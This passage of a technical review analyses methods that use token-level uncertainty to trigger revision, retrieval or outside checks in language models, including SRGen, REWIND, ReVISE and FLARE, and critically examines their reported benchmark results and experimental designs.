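Mu and colleagues' method, SRGen, avoids the problem of going back by acting just before the model chooses a token. It compares the entropy H_t of the coming token with the entropies of the previous N tokens, and intervenes if

H_t > μ + k × σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of those N entropies. The default settings are N = 25 and k = 4. If recent entropies average 0.15 nats with a standard deviation of 0.10, the threshold is 0.55. If they average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.3, it is 1.8. An entropy of 1 nat would therefore trigger an intervention in the first passage but not in the second.

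A fixed entropy threshold would not transfer between models. Mu and colleagues measured an entropy of 0.0002 nats for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 0.66 for Qwen3-32B at the last token of a greedily decoded answer. A threshold low enough to work for the first model would trigger revision constantly in the second.

A spike in entropy raises the rolling threshold while it remains in the window, because it increases both the mean and the standard deviation. With 24 entropies of 0.1 and one of 2.0, the threshold is about 1.7, so a second spike of 1.5 would not trigger an intervention until the first had left the window. This prevents repeated interventions during one burst of uncertainty, but it can also cause the method to miss a separate mistake a few words later.

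When the rule fires, the system fits a correction vector δ and adds it to the top layer's hidden state before the model computes its logits. It starts with δ = 0 and takes three gradient steps to reduce

loss = (1 − λ) × L_past + λ × H_next

H_next is the entropy of the next token, so reducing it pushes the model towards a clear choice. L_past is the negative log-probability of the text so far, computed with the same δ added at every earlier position. It penalises corrections that would have made the existing text unlikely. Small values of λ, such as 0.05, worked well. The model then picks its token, and the system discards δ.

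The table shows some of the results as the percentage of correct answers, averaged over five runs. Self-Refine has the model criticise and rewrite a finished answer. AMC is an easier competition than AIME, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model and test | Ordinary answer | Self-Refine | SRGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2024 | 14.6 | 15.3 | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME 2024 | 49.3 | 52.0 | 61.3 |
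| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AMC | 51.0 | 51.6 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 76.7 | 76.7 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, GPQA | 63.5 | 64.9 | 65.7 |

The largest gains are on AIME, which has only 30 problems a year, so a 12-point gain is between three and four more problems solved per run. On MATH500, with greedy decoding, accuracy rose from 63.8% to 69.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but only from 85.6% to 87.2% for the DeepSeek model. On 100 MATH500 problems, the method took 17% longer than ordinary generation, while Self-Refine more than doubled the time. The method needs access to gradients as well as hidden states.

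It is less clear how much of the gain comes from resolving uncertainty. Mu and colleagues still found a substantial gain with λ = 0, when the loss does not penalize entropy and δ only fits the model more closely to its own text. Applying the same correction at randomly chosen tokens would show how much the choice of token contributes. The method also seems to make right answers more frequent without enabling the model to solve new problems. As the number of samples per problem grew, the share of problems solved at least once converged with the unmodified model's.

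### Going back and rewriting

If the mistake is already in the text, the system has to remove it. *REWIND* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds on Power Sampling, which writes an answer in up to 16 blocks. After each block, Power Sampling cuts the text at a random point, has the model rewrite the rest, and keeps either the old ending or the new one, repeating this process ten times. *REWIND* adds one more rewrite, for which it uses entropy to choose the cut point.

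1. The system finds the token with the highest entropy in the answer so far.
2. It looks at that token and the five before it, and finds the sharpest rise in entropy from one token to the next.
3. It searches up to ten tokens further back for a delimiter, such as a full stop or line break, and cuts just after it. If there is no delimiter, it cuts at the rise.
4. The model rewrites everything after the cut, and the system compares the two endings.

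Suppose entropy is low up to the end of a sentence, and the next five tokens have entropies of 0.2, 1.4, 1.5, 0.9 and 1.8. Entropy peaks at the fifth token but rises most sharply at the second. The system treats the second token as the likely start of the problem, because a peak may be the delayed effect of an earlier unstable choice. It then cuts just after the full stop.

To compare the endings, the system adds up a score over the tokens of each, up to the length of the shorter one:

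score = Σ_t [α × log p(z_t) − log q(z_t)]

Here z_t is the token the model wrote, p is its ordinary probability, and q is its probability at the temperature used for sampling. The system keeps the new ending if it scores higher than the old one, and otherwise keeps it with probability exp(new score − old score).

Ding and colleagues set α = 4 and the temperature to 0.25. If the model samples from the whole vocabulary at that temperature, the probability of the chosen token cancels out and each term becomes log Σ_v p(v)^4, which is 0 when the model is certain and −2.08 when it is split evenly between two tokens. A new ending that has one more such split than the old one but is otherwise the same would be kept one time in eight. The test for keeping a rewrite is therefore another measure of uncertainty, and a confident but wrong ending will readily pass it.

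### Does entropy find good places to cut?

To check whether entropy is related to errors, Ding and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each MATH500 question from Qwen2.5-Math-7B at temperature 1. Mean token entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.746. The sharpest rise in entropy scored 0.724 and the peak 0.677. These figures compare answers to different questions, so differences in difficulty could explain part of the separation. But on the 463 questions that had both right and wrong answers, mean entropy was higher for the wrong ones in 88% of cases, and by 112% on average. The averages count every token equally, so a few long, rambling answers produced at this high temperature may have inflated the difference.

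Wrong answers also had higher entropy on questions that the model usually got right. This suggests that entropy could be a useful trigger for revision, because another attempt is most likely to fix those errors.

Adding the guided rewrite raised accuracy on MATH500 from 72.6% to 77.6%, averaged over three runs. In an average run, 46 answers that were wrong with random cuts alone became right, and 21 that were right became wrong, though two random procedures would disagree on some questions anyway. On AIME 2025, a DeepSeek reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters improved from 16.67% to 26.67%, an average of three more problems out of 30 per run over three runs. REWIND had the highest average in all 15 combinations of model and test, but its smallest gain over random cuts, 0.51 points on GPQA, amounts to one question.

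The ablations vary the extra rewrite while keeping the ten random ones. The figures are for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500.

| Where the extra rewrite starts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No extra rewrite | 72.6% |
| Random delimiter anywhere in the answer | 73.2% |
| Entropy peak, moved back to a delimiter | 74.2% |
| Sharpest rise, not moved | 75.0% |
| Random token near the peak, moved back to a delimiter | 75.2% |
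| Sharpest rise, moved back to a delimiter | 77.6% |

The comparison with a random delimiter is the fairest test of entropy because both methods use the same number of rewrites, and entropy scores 4.4 points higher. The evidence for stepping back to the sharpest rise is weaker. The alternative in the fifth row picks a token from the same small window and then looks for a delimiter in the same way, so the two must often cut at the same place. The 2.4-point gap between them is therefore surprisingly large, and chance could account for much of it, since the main results varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.6 to 2.0 points.

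Replacing entropy with one minus the top probability, a closely related signal, lowered accuracy to 70.6%, which is below the accuracy with no rewriting. Adding more kinds of delimiter lowered it to 74.0%. The published setting was the best of about 20 variants that Ding and colleagues tried on the same 500 questions, so its advantage is likely to be smaller on new questions. The gains with the other two models and on programming tasks suggest that some of the advantage would remain.

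The whole procedure generates about nine times as many tokens as a single answer, nearly all of them in the random rewrites. With a similar amount of computation, an operator could sample nine or ten answers and take a majority vote. Picking the most probable of ten answers scored 73.0% in the main comparison, but the comparison didn't include a majority vote, so it doesn't show that rewriting is the better use of the computation.

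REWIND still failed on 22.4% of the problems. Ding and colleagues inspected these failures by hand and found that in a third of them, the model made a confident error with no noticeable spike in uncertainty. In the other two-thirds, the system found a spike and rewrote the text, but the answer stayed wrong. Better triggers alone would therefore not fix most of the failures. The guided rewrites also occurred at only about three distinct positions per problem, which suggests that the highest spike often stayed in the same place and the system kept returning to it.

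### Reflecting instead of stopping

When a system samples many lines of reasoning and takes a vote, an existing method called DeepConf saves computation by stopping any line whose confidence falls too low. *Reflective Confidence* (Zeng, Yang and Wang, 2025) instead uses the same signal to ask the model to reconsider.

The confidence at each token depends on the k most probable candidates:

C = −(1/k) × Σ_j log p_j

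With k = 4, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give C = 3.46, while four equal probabilities give C = 1.39. Zeng and colleagues omit the minus sign from the formula, which would reverse this order, but they describe high values as confident. The system averages C over a sliding window of recent tokens so that one odd word does not trigger a revision.

To set the threshold, the system runs 16 warm-up attempts to the end, records the lowest windowed confidence in each, and takes the 10th percentile of these minimums. When confidence in a later attempt drops below the threshold, the system pauses the attempt and prompts the model with the problem, the partial reasoning and an instruction to find and correct the flaw. It then adds the correction to the end of the partial reasoning and lets the model continue. The system doesn't have to locate the mistake, but the mistake stays in the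 text, and the model has to follow the correction instead.

On AIME 2025, with Qwen3-8B and 32 attempts per problem, a plain vote solved 21 of the 30 problems (70.0%), DeepConf 22 (73.3%) and reflection 25 (83.3%). Zeng and colleagues also tried going back to the last sentence and regenerating from there, which solved 23. Reflection used 8% more tokens than the plain vote.

The size of the gain is hard to explain. Under the given definition, the 10th percentile of 16 minimums is the second-lowest. If the warm-up attempts come from the same problem, a new attempt has about a 12% chance of falling below that value, so the system would interrupt about two of the remaining 16 attempts. Changing two votes per problem could correct the answers to four problems only if the votes were very close. With two attempts per problem, the trigger should fire about half the time. In that setting, reflection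 solved 24 problems, compared with 19 for the plain vote.

Zeng and colleagues report that 65.8% of the interrupted attempts ended in a right answer, compared with 35.4% when the system regenerated the last sentence. Some of the interrupted attempts would have succeeded anyway, so this "salvage rate" does not measure how many the interruption repaired. Letting the same attempts run on without interruption would show how many succeed on their own.

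### Mistakes or points of choice?

These methods work best if uncertainty peaks where the reasoning goes wrong. Much of the evidence suggests that peaks mark points where the model could continue in several ways, whether or not it then makes a mistake. The tokens that SRGen flagged most often in two reasoning models were words such as "so", "but", "maybe", "let" and "if", which start a new step or change the direction of the reasoning. In Ding and colleagues' data, the highest entropy in an answer averaged 3.15 nats for right answers, equivalent to a choice among 23 equally likely tokens, and 3.79 nats for wrong ones. Nearly every solution has a high peak, so the presence of one is weak evidence of a mistake.

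A point of choice can still be a good place to cut, because a different choice there leads to a genuinely different solution. Ding and colleagues' benchmarks don't label the first wrong step, so their results show how useful the cuts are but not whether they fall on mistakes.

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested location directly, using hidden states. They took wrong solutions to hard mathematics problems from the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 and split them into steps of at least 400 tokens. From the ends of about 60% of the steps, they had the model continue several times, and recorded the share of continuations V_t that reached the right answer. They then defined the best value still reachable from step t as

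V*_t = max V_t' over all t' ≥ t

The solution counts as unrecoverable from the first step where V*_t is 0.1 or less. Because V*_t takes the maximum over later steps, a solution doesn't count as unrecoverable if the model does badly for a few steps and then recovers.

By this measure, more than half of the wrong solutions were unrecoverable from the start, so cutting them at any point and trying again would probably not have saved them. Others remained recoverable to the end, and a fresh attempt at the last part could have fixed them. Only the rest became unrecoverable partway through, and finding the right place to cut matters most for these.

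The probes did not find the critical step more accurately than a rule that ignores the content and always guesses the same fraction of the way through the solution. The rule relies on the critical step tending to come late, at a median of 70% of the way through for the smaller model and 75% for the larger. On the smaller model, the rule's guess was within two steps of the critical step 46.9% of the time. A probe trained for the task did so 46.3% of the time and did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. On the larger model, a different probe reached 42.9%, compared with 50.3% for the rule. Adding statistics about the next-token probabilities did not improve that probe.

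Guessing within two steps is far easier than finding the exact token, as REWIND tries to do, because such a guess can be off by 800 tokens or more. But the result doesn't prove that the information is missing. Subhnil and colleagues labelled each step from only 4 to 16 continuations, and for about half of the solutions, the hidden state they used for the final step came from an earlier step. Averaging five probes beat the rule by 2.6 points in one of two configurations, which may reflect a weak signal.

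Running continuations finds the mistaken step more reliably but takes more computation. A search that tested an average of 6.6 positions per solution came within two steps of the right place in 80.4% of cases. This figure is optimistic because the search used the same continuations that defined the right place. With four or more continuations per position, the search would need at least 26 continuations to locate one mistake.

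The critical step comes late, which also weakens the case for acting early. In these solutions, the model usually had a chance of recovering until well past the middle. The measurements may exaggerate this, because each continuation was limited to 4,096 tokens, and one that started early in a long solution may have reached that limit before finishing.

When used as a trigger, a probe trained on ordinary correctness labels also tends to miss the errors where the system most needs to go back, and to catch those that a fresh attempt would fix. On the larger model, it rated 81% of the solutions that had become unrecoverable at some step as more likely right than wrong, compared with 47% of those that stayed recoverable.

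### Models trained to trigger themselves

A developer can train the model to produce the trigger as part of its text, instead of reading a signal and applying a rule. *ReVISE* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2025) adds a special "refine" token to the vocabulary. After each answer, the model generates either this token, followed by a revised solution, or the token that ends its output. The trigger is the probability of refining compared with that of ending, so an operator could still read it and adjust the threshold.

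Training has two stages, and both use pairs of preferred and rejected continuations. In the first, the model answers training questions and a program marks the answers. Ending is preferred over refining after a right answer, and the reverse after a wrong one. In the second stage, the preferred continuation of a wrong answer is the refine token followed by a correct solution from the training data, so the model also learns what to write after the refine token.

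Llama 3.2 1B did better when it learned the two tasks one after the other than when it learned them at once. It scored 28.1% on GSM8K instead of 22.6%, and the trigger separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.76 instead of 0.71.

Lee and colleagues compare ReVISE with other uses of the same training data, as Kamoi and colleagues recommend. On GSM8K, the model scored 22.1% after fine-tuning on the given solutions and 26.2% when its own correct solutions were added. For Llama 3.1 8B on MATH-500, the same two methods gave 27.8% and 30.8%, and ReVISE gave 33.6%. ReVISE therefore beat the better alternative by two to three points, for small models with low starting scores.

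Revising the flagged answer also worked better than discarding it and starting again. But the fresh attempts used a temperature of 0.7 while the revisions used greedy decoding, and this difference probably favoured revision. The probability used for the trigger, that the model would end after a given answer, also helped with voting. Weighting each of eight answers by this probability gave an accuracy of 33.9%, compared with 33.2% for an ordinary vote.

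*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), separates judging from solving more sharply. They used reinforcement learning to train three Qwen2.5 models to judge their own answers to mathematics problems, rewarding only correct verdicts. For comparison, they trained the same models in the usual way, rewarding correct solutions. The table shows average accuracy at solving problems from six benchmarks and at judging solutions written by a DeepSeek model.

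| Model | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to judge | Judging, untrained | Judging, trained to solve | Judging, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2 | 21.7 | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3B | 28.5 | 29.5 | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7B | 38.9 | 38.4 | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Models trained only to judge solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them. This is less remarkable for the smallest model, because training it to solve problems only raised its majority-vote score on MATH500 from 52.2% to 54.2%. Chen and colleagues also conclude that learning to solve problems does not teach a model to judge. This holds for the two smaller models, but training the largest to solve problems improved its judging by 4.4 points, almost as much as the 5.0 points from training it to judge.

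The models trained to judge wrote much shorter solutions. The largest used 1,152 tokens on average instead of 4,458. Chen and colleagues suggest that this largest model had learned to check its work only when something was wrong. In support, they report that the models trained to judge recovered more often from mistakes that GPT-4.1 had planted in partial solutions. Alternating between the two kinds of training worked best for solving problems, with an average of 40.3% for the largest model. None of these models produces a separate trigger for checking that an operator could read or adjust.

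### Recovery that the text does not show

Silver and colleagues cautioned that recovery from planted mistakes may be a poor guide to recovery from natural ones. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of four open-weight models. In 55% to 78% of cases on GSM8K problems, three DeepSeek models carried the error through to a wrong conclusion in their reasoning but then gave the right final answer. They openly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of cases, while the smaller Qwen3-4B did so in 43%.

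Without planted errors, this silent recovery was rare. On GSM8K, wrong reasoning preceded a right answer in at most 1.9% of all cases. The models seldom reasoned wrongly on these problems, so a fairer measure counts only the cases where they reached a wrong conclusion. They recovered in about 5% to 11% of those, still far less often than with planted errors. A natural mistake comes from the model's own calculation, so the same computation is likely to reproduce it, whereas a planted error contradicts what the model would have calculated.

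Phan and colleagues looked for the recovery in the hidden states. They averaged the states over the tokens of each final answer, and subtracted the average for ordinary runs from the average for runs that had recovered from a planted error. Adding the resulting "critique vector" v to the hidden state h at one layer,

h' = h + α × v

made the models more critical when α was positive and less so when it was negative. With α = 1, they found about 5 points more of the mistakes in a set of worked mathematics solutions. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM8K problems with planted errors rose from 77% to nearly 90%, and with α = −1 it fell to just over 50%.

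The effect was small on unaltered problems. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model gained 3.4 points on AIME 2024, or one problem, and 0.7 points on MATH500. Qwen3-4B improved from 57.7% to 62.9% on GSM8K, but it had scored 96% on that test in the paper's earlier experiment, so whatever lowered the 57.7% score may account for some of the gain.

The vector acts on every token, however confident the model is, and in some tests it made Qwen3-4B reject correct solutions more often. Phan and colleagues give this constant steering as one likely reason the gains were modest. A natural remedy would be to add the vector only when a signal such as SRGen's rolling threshold triggers it.

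## Using uncertainty to decide when to seek outside evidence

Most of the triggers so far send a doubtful answer back to the model that wrote it. A system can instead use the uncertainty signal to start an external check, such as running a program's tests, searching for documents or asking a person, and use the result to guide the revision. The signal then doesn't need to be as accurate, because a false alarm leads to an unnecessary check but not necessarily to the loss of a right answer.

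A check that returns a verdict protects right answers. If the tests pass, the system keeps the program, however uncertain the model was. Let d be the share of flagged wrong answers that the check rejects, and e the share of flagged right answers that it rejects by mistake. With the earlier symbols,

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × H × d × r − a × F × e × h

In the earlier example of Llama on BoolQ, the gate produced about 85 repairs and 32 harms. If a check with d = 0.9 and e = 0.05 existed for those questions, adding it would leave about 77 repairs and 2 harms.

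The verdict doesn't raise the repair rate r, because it doesn't contain the right answer. A retrieved document might contain it, but experiments by Kashani Motlagh and colleagues showed that a document doesn't stop the model from changing answers that were already right. Finding an error and having the means to fix it are therefore separate problems that require different kinds of outside help.

### Regenerating programs with and without tests

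In *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) compared a signal used alone with a loop that runs tests. They first measured how well five signals predict whether a program passes its tests on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. The table gives each signal's correlation with passing, which should be negative for a measure of uncertainty and positive for a measure of confidence.

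| Signal | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | −0.42 | −0.23 | −0.22 |
| Stated confidence | −0.33 | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| Entropy over reworded prompts | −0.63 | −0.48 | 0.02 |
| Semantic entropy probe | −0.20 | −0.48 | −0.42 |
| "P(True)" | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.30 |

For the last row, Rakasi and colleagues sampled several programs for each problem, ran the tests on all of them, and used the share that passed. This differs from the P(True) of Kadavath and colleagues, in which a model judges its own answer. The share that passed predicts whether another program from the same model will pass, but it can't replace running tests because calculating it requires running them. Any score above zero also means that the system already has a program that works. The DeepSeek figure may be for a different model, since the paper plots this signal for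 a DeepSeek reasoning model that solved only 6 of 100 problems.

The researchers chose the semantic entropy probe for the correction experiments because it takes little compute. Each model wrote one program with greedy decoding. If the probe's score was above a threshold, the model sampled new programs until one scored below it, for at most five attempts. A second version of the loop continued until a program passed all its tests. The researchers ran both versions on HumanEval and on BigCodeBench, whose harder tasks use real software libraries. The table shows the number of problems solved, converted from the reported percentages.

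| Model and test | First program | Regenerated on the probe's score | Regenerated until tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HumanEval | 12 of 31 | 9 | 14 |
| Qwen, HumanEval | 25 of 31 | 24 | 27 |
| DeepSeek, HumanEval | 19 of 31 | 18 | 27 |
| Llama, BigCodeBench | 42 of 155 | 37 | 57 |
| Qwen, BigCodeBench | 46 of 155 | 40 | 58 |
| DeepSeek, BigCodeBench | 28 of 155 | 37 | 59 |

Regeneration guided by the probe lowered accuracy in five of the six cases, but the losses were small. The HumanEval results cover only 31 problems, so the 3.23-point drops for Qwen and DeepSeek are one problem each. On BigCodeBench, the two losses total 11 problems and the one gain is 9. These results are good evidence that the loop doesn't improve accuracy, but weaker evidence that it lowers it.

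The loop may not have helped because, judging by its running time, it mostly replaced programs that were already right. On HumanEval, Qwen's loop took 4.1 times as long as generating a single program. If every attempt took about as long as the first, the system must have regenerated at least 60% of the programs, although only 19% were wrong. The researchers had chosen the threshold that best predicted high semantic entropy, without considering how many programs regeneration would fix or break.

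They also tried reading the probe before the model wrote any code, and switching to a more careful way of choosing tokens if the score was high. This lowered accuracy in four of six cases.

The paper's figures are sometimes inconsistent. The text says this second method did worse in five of six HumanEval configurations, but the table lists only three configurations, and the method did worse in two of them. The conference abstract, by Lalwani, Rakasi and colleagues, says regeneration did worse in 11 of 12 cases and the second method in 10 of 12, while the full paper gives 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. The accuracy of Qwen's probe is 68% in a table and 96% in the text. The tables of solved problems are safer to rely on, because their figures are at least consistent with whole numbers of problems, apart from one small discrepancy.

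### What the tests contributed

The loop that ran tests raised accuracy by 6 to 26 percentage points on HumanEval and by 8 to 20 on BigCodeBench. But the same tests appear to have been used both to stop the loop and to score its answers, since Rakasi and colleagues describe no separate set. If so, accuracy could not have fallen, because the loop stopped revising any answer that passed the scoring tests. Huang and colleagues criticised experiments that used the answer key in the same way.

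The gain mostly measures how often at least one of several attempts passes. If a model solves a problem on 20% of its attempts, five attempts will produce a passing program 67% of the time, even if the model learns nothing from its failures. The paper doesn't describe giving the model the test output, so the loop may have just resampled until a program passed. A fairer comparison would allow the same number of attempts in both columns, instead of one for the first program and several for the last column.

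Running tests is still a legitimate way to improve a program when the tests exist beforehand. It is unclear, though, how many of the accepted programs would pass tests the loop had not used. A researcher could measure this by stopping the loop when a program passes the original HumanEval tests, then scoring that program on HumanEval+, which adds stronger tests to the same problems. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) includes HumanEval+ among its benchmarks.

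The experiment by Rakasi and colleagues doesn't establish their conclusion that signals that require little compute are most useful for deciding when to run tests. The method description suggests that the probe also started the loop that ran tests, but on BigCodeBench that loop took 5 to 6 times as long as a single program, averaged over all problems. With a limit of five attempts, the probe can't have kept many programs out of the loop. The paper also doesn't compare testing every program with testing only the flagged ones, which would show how many test runs the probe avoids and how many failures it misses. For short programs, avoiding test runs would hardly matter because the tests finish quickly.

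### Asking a teacher that knows no more than the student

Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026), in *What Am I Missing?*, tested whether asking a second model a question can help a model recover from a failing line of reasoning. A "student" model works on a mathematics problem, and at intervals the system pauses it and has it write several questions about its latest step. A probe reads the student's hidden state before and after each question and predicts how often the student would reach the right answer. If the lowest prediction is 0.6 or less, the system sends the question with the highest prediction to a "teacher" model. The student then rewrites the step with the teacher's reply in its input.

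In most of the experiments, the teacher was the same model with the same information, and it was instructed not to give the final answer. This makes the method closer to intrinsic self-correction than to an external check. The only outside signal came from a separate model that scores steps of mathematical reasoning. The "adaptive" version consulted the probe only at steps that this model scored poorly.

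The evidence on the probe's calibration is mixed. The paper's text gives Brier scores (the average squared gap between a predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better) that improve from 0.157 for Qwen3 1.7B to 0.121 for Qwen3 14B. The appendix instead gives 0.197 for the 1.7B model, 0.209 for the 4B and 0.195 for the 14B, which is no clear improvement with size. A score of 0.20 is not impressive, because if 72% of the answers are right, predicting 72% every time would achieve it.

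The next table shows accuracy by majority vote without questions and with the adaptive version. In thinking mode, the models write long reasoning before they answer.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 90.6 → 93.1 | 86.6 → 85.6 | 36.7 → 30.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 96.0 → 95.4 | 88.5 → 89.1 | 43.3 → 36.7 |
| Qwen3 4B, thinking | 95.2 → 96.1 | 96.7 → 95.8 | 76.7 → 80.8 |
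| Qwen3 14B, thinking | 96.6 → 96.6 | 97.1 → 96.0 | 80.0 → 81.8 |

Accuracy rose about as often as it fell. Luo and colleagues consider only the 4B model's gain on GSM8K significant, and even there the confidence intervals overlap. The changes on AIME were two problems at most.

Across the models without thinking mode, the adaptive version flagged 539 of 3,839 cases and intervened in them. The student's original majority answer was wrong in 51.4% of the flagged cases. By a calculation from the paper's subgroups, the questions raised accuracy by an average of 7.4 points on the wrong cases and lowered it by the same amount on the right ones. The net gain was 0.22 points among the flagged cases and 0.03 over all cases. When the questions help and harm at equal rates, intervening raises accuracy only if the original answers are less than 50% likely to be right. The flagged answers were right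 48.6% of the time, so intervening on them could achieve almost nothing.

Some of this symmetry is probably regression to the mean. On problems where all five original samples were right, accuracy fell by 13.8 points, but it could not have risen, and five new samples would have included a few mistakes anyway. The same effect inflates the 19.3-point gain in cases where all five samples agreed on a wrong answer, and there were only 28 of these. Sampling again at the same step without asking a question would show how much of each change the question caused.

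The separate scoring model may account for much of the system's ability to detect errors. When the system consulted the probe at fixed intervals and ignored the step scores, only 29.7% of the flagged cases were wrong, and accuracy on them fell by 1.3 points. The teacher did little to fix errors. By a rough count of key phrases, its replies on MATH-500 corrected the student in 3% to 6% of cases and confirmed the student's work in 22% to 25%. Replacing the 1.7B model's teacher with the 14B model helped slightly in the adaptive version. With fixed intervals, it gave worse results than the student's own replies, so a better-informed teacher did not help when it was consulted at the wrong times.

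### Searching for a fact in mid-answer

A model that lacks a fact needs outside material. *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu et al., 2023) introduced FLARE, an early system that uses uncertainty to decide when to look for it. The model drafts its next sentence, and the system keeps the draft if every token has a probability of at least θ, a set threshold. Otherwise, the system searches for documents, and the model rewrites the sentence with those documents in its input. The search query is the draft without its least probable words, so that a wrong guess doesn't distort the results. For example, if the model drafts that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania but gives the university's name a low probability, the query omits that name.

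Jiang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on up to 500 questions from each dataset. On questions that require combining two facts from Wikipedia, it answered 28.2% correctly without searching, 39.4% with one search at the start and 51.0% with FLARE. Most of the advantage over a single search came from using a draft of the next sentence as the query. A system that searched at every sentence scored 48.8% with that query and 39.0% with the previous sentence instead. Leaving improbable words out of the query added about 2 points.

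The timing of searches seems to have mattered more on StrategyQA, where many questions need only general knowledge. A single search lowered accuracy there from 72.9% to 68.6%, while FLARE raised it to 77.3%. Accuracy declined once the system searched for more than half of the sentences, because unnecessary documents interfered with answers that would have been right. On the Wikipedia questions, accuracy leveled off when the system searched for about 60% of sentences.

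Newer uncertainty signals require fewer searches. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trains a model to state its confidence or mark uncertain passages, and both methods outperform FLARE while searching much less often. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) finds that raising the uncertainty threshold for searching reduces searches with little loss of accuracy. However, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), standard uncertainty measures may not rise even when the retrieved evidence contradicts the answer. A lower score after a search therefore doesn't prove that the search helped.

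### A web agent that asks for advice

An agent is a model that works in steps and uses tools, so it has many more points at which it might need help. In *ExpSeek*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built agents from Qwen3 8B and 32B that answer questions by searching the web and opening pages. They used 170 training questions to compile a store of past mistakes, each with an explanation and a hint for avoiding it. When the trigger fires, a much larger model, Qwen3 235B, reads the agent's history, selects relevant entries and writes advice for the current step.

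The system uses the average token entropy of the agent's latest step to decide whether to intervene with advice. To set the threshold, the researchers used a larger model to mark steps as right or wrong, then fitted a logistic regression to find the entropy at which a step is equally likely to be right or wrong. They repeated the fit on 1,000 resampled versions of the data to get a range of thresholds. The system never intervenes below this range and always intervenes above it. Within the range, the probability of intervening rises linearly with entropy. For the 8B agent's final answers, the range is 0.225 to 0.257 nats, so the system gives advice half the time when the entropy is 0.241. After each intervention, the system does not intervene on the next step.

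Entropy separated wrong final answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.72. The AUROC was only 0.62 on earlier steps, where a good agent may be uncertain because it is still exploring. Average accuracy over four benchmarks still rose from 32.2% to 41.5% for the 8B agent and from 37.8% to 45.3% for the 32B agent.

These gains came more from the advice than from its timing. The next table compares the entropy trigger with a rule that intervenes as often as the system allows, for the 8B agent on two of the benchmarks.

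| Trigger | GAIA accuracy | GAIA time | xbench accuracy | xbench time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 29.1% | 67 s | 25.6% | 51 s |
| Whenever allowed | 38.8% | 330 s | 36.4% | 300 s |
| High entropy | 36.9% | 128 s | 37.2% | 144 s |

The entropy trigger achieved similar accuracy in less than half the time, but the comparison doesn't include a trigger that fired equally often at random, which might have saved as much time. Unlike Luo and colleagues' teacher, the adviser had something to add. It was about 30 times the size of the 8B agent and drew on mistakes that the researchers had identified using known answers. The adviser didn't have to be larger than the agent to help, since a 4B adviser raised the 32B agent's accuracy by 5.2 points on GAIA and 9.7 on xbench.

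### Checks saved and errors missed

When a check takes a lot of resources, the developer has to decide how many errors to let through in order to run fewer checks. *Heteroskedastic Signals in Budgeted LLM Verification* (Yang, 2026) provides figures for an example in which Qwen3 8B answered 5,000 mathematics problems and got 1,235 (24.7%) wrong. Answers were selected for checking using a score computed from token probabilities. With a budget of 10% of the resources needed to check every answer, 52.4% of the checks found an error, and with a budget of 30%, 32.0% did. About 24% of random checks found an error at either budget.

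If Yang's checks had all cost the same, the two budgets would correspond to a strict threshold and a looser one.

| | Strict threshold | Looser threshold | Check everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks run | 500 | 1,500 | 5,000 |
| Checks saved | 4,500 | 3,500 | 0 |
| Errors found | 262 | 480 | 1,235 |
| Errors missed | 973 | 755 | 0 |
| Checks per error found | 1.9 | 3.1 | 4.0 |

The looser threshold is never the best choice, because the 1,000 checks it adds find errors at the same rate as checking the remaining answers would. The added checks find 218 errors, and the 3,500 answers left unchecked contain 755, which is one error for every 4.6 answers in both groups. Beyond the most uncertain tenth of the answers, the signal no longer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. An operator willing to run 4.6 checks to find one error should therefore check everything, and one who isn't should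 stop at the strict threshold.

The loop that ran tests repaired 31 of DeepSeek's 127 failing programs on BigCodeBench, about a quarter. At that rate, the strict threshold would require about 8 checks per repaired answer, not counting checks on the new attempts. Finding errors that the loop can't repair still has some value, because the system can withhold those answers or pass them to a person.

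The right threshold may differ within one workload. On MBPP, a set of simple programming problems, Yang divided answers into four groups by the estimated resources needed to check them and set a separate threshold for each group. At a 20% budget, this raised the share of checks that found an error from 68.6% to 83.7% for Llama 3 8B. On the mathematics problems at a 10% budget, separate thresholds lowered Qwen's share from 52.4% to 32.2%. A developer has to test both a single threshold and separate thresholds on marked answers.

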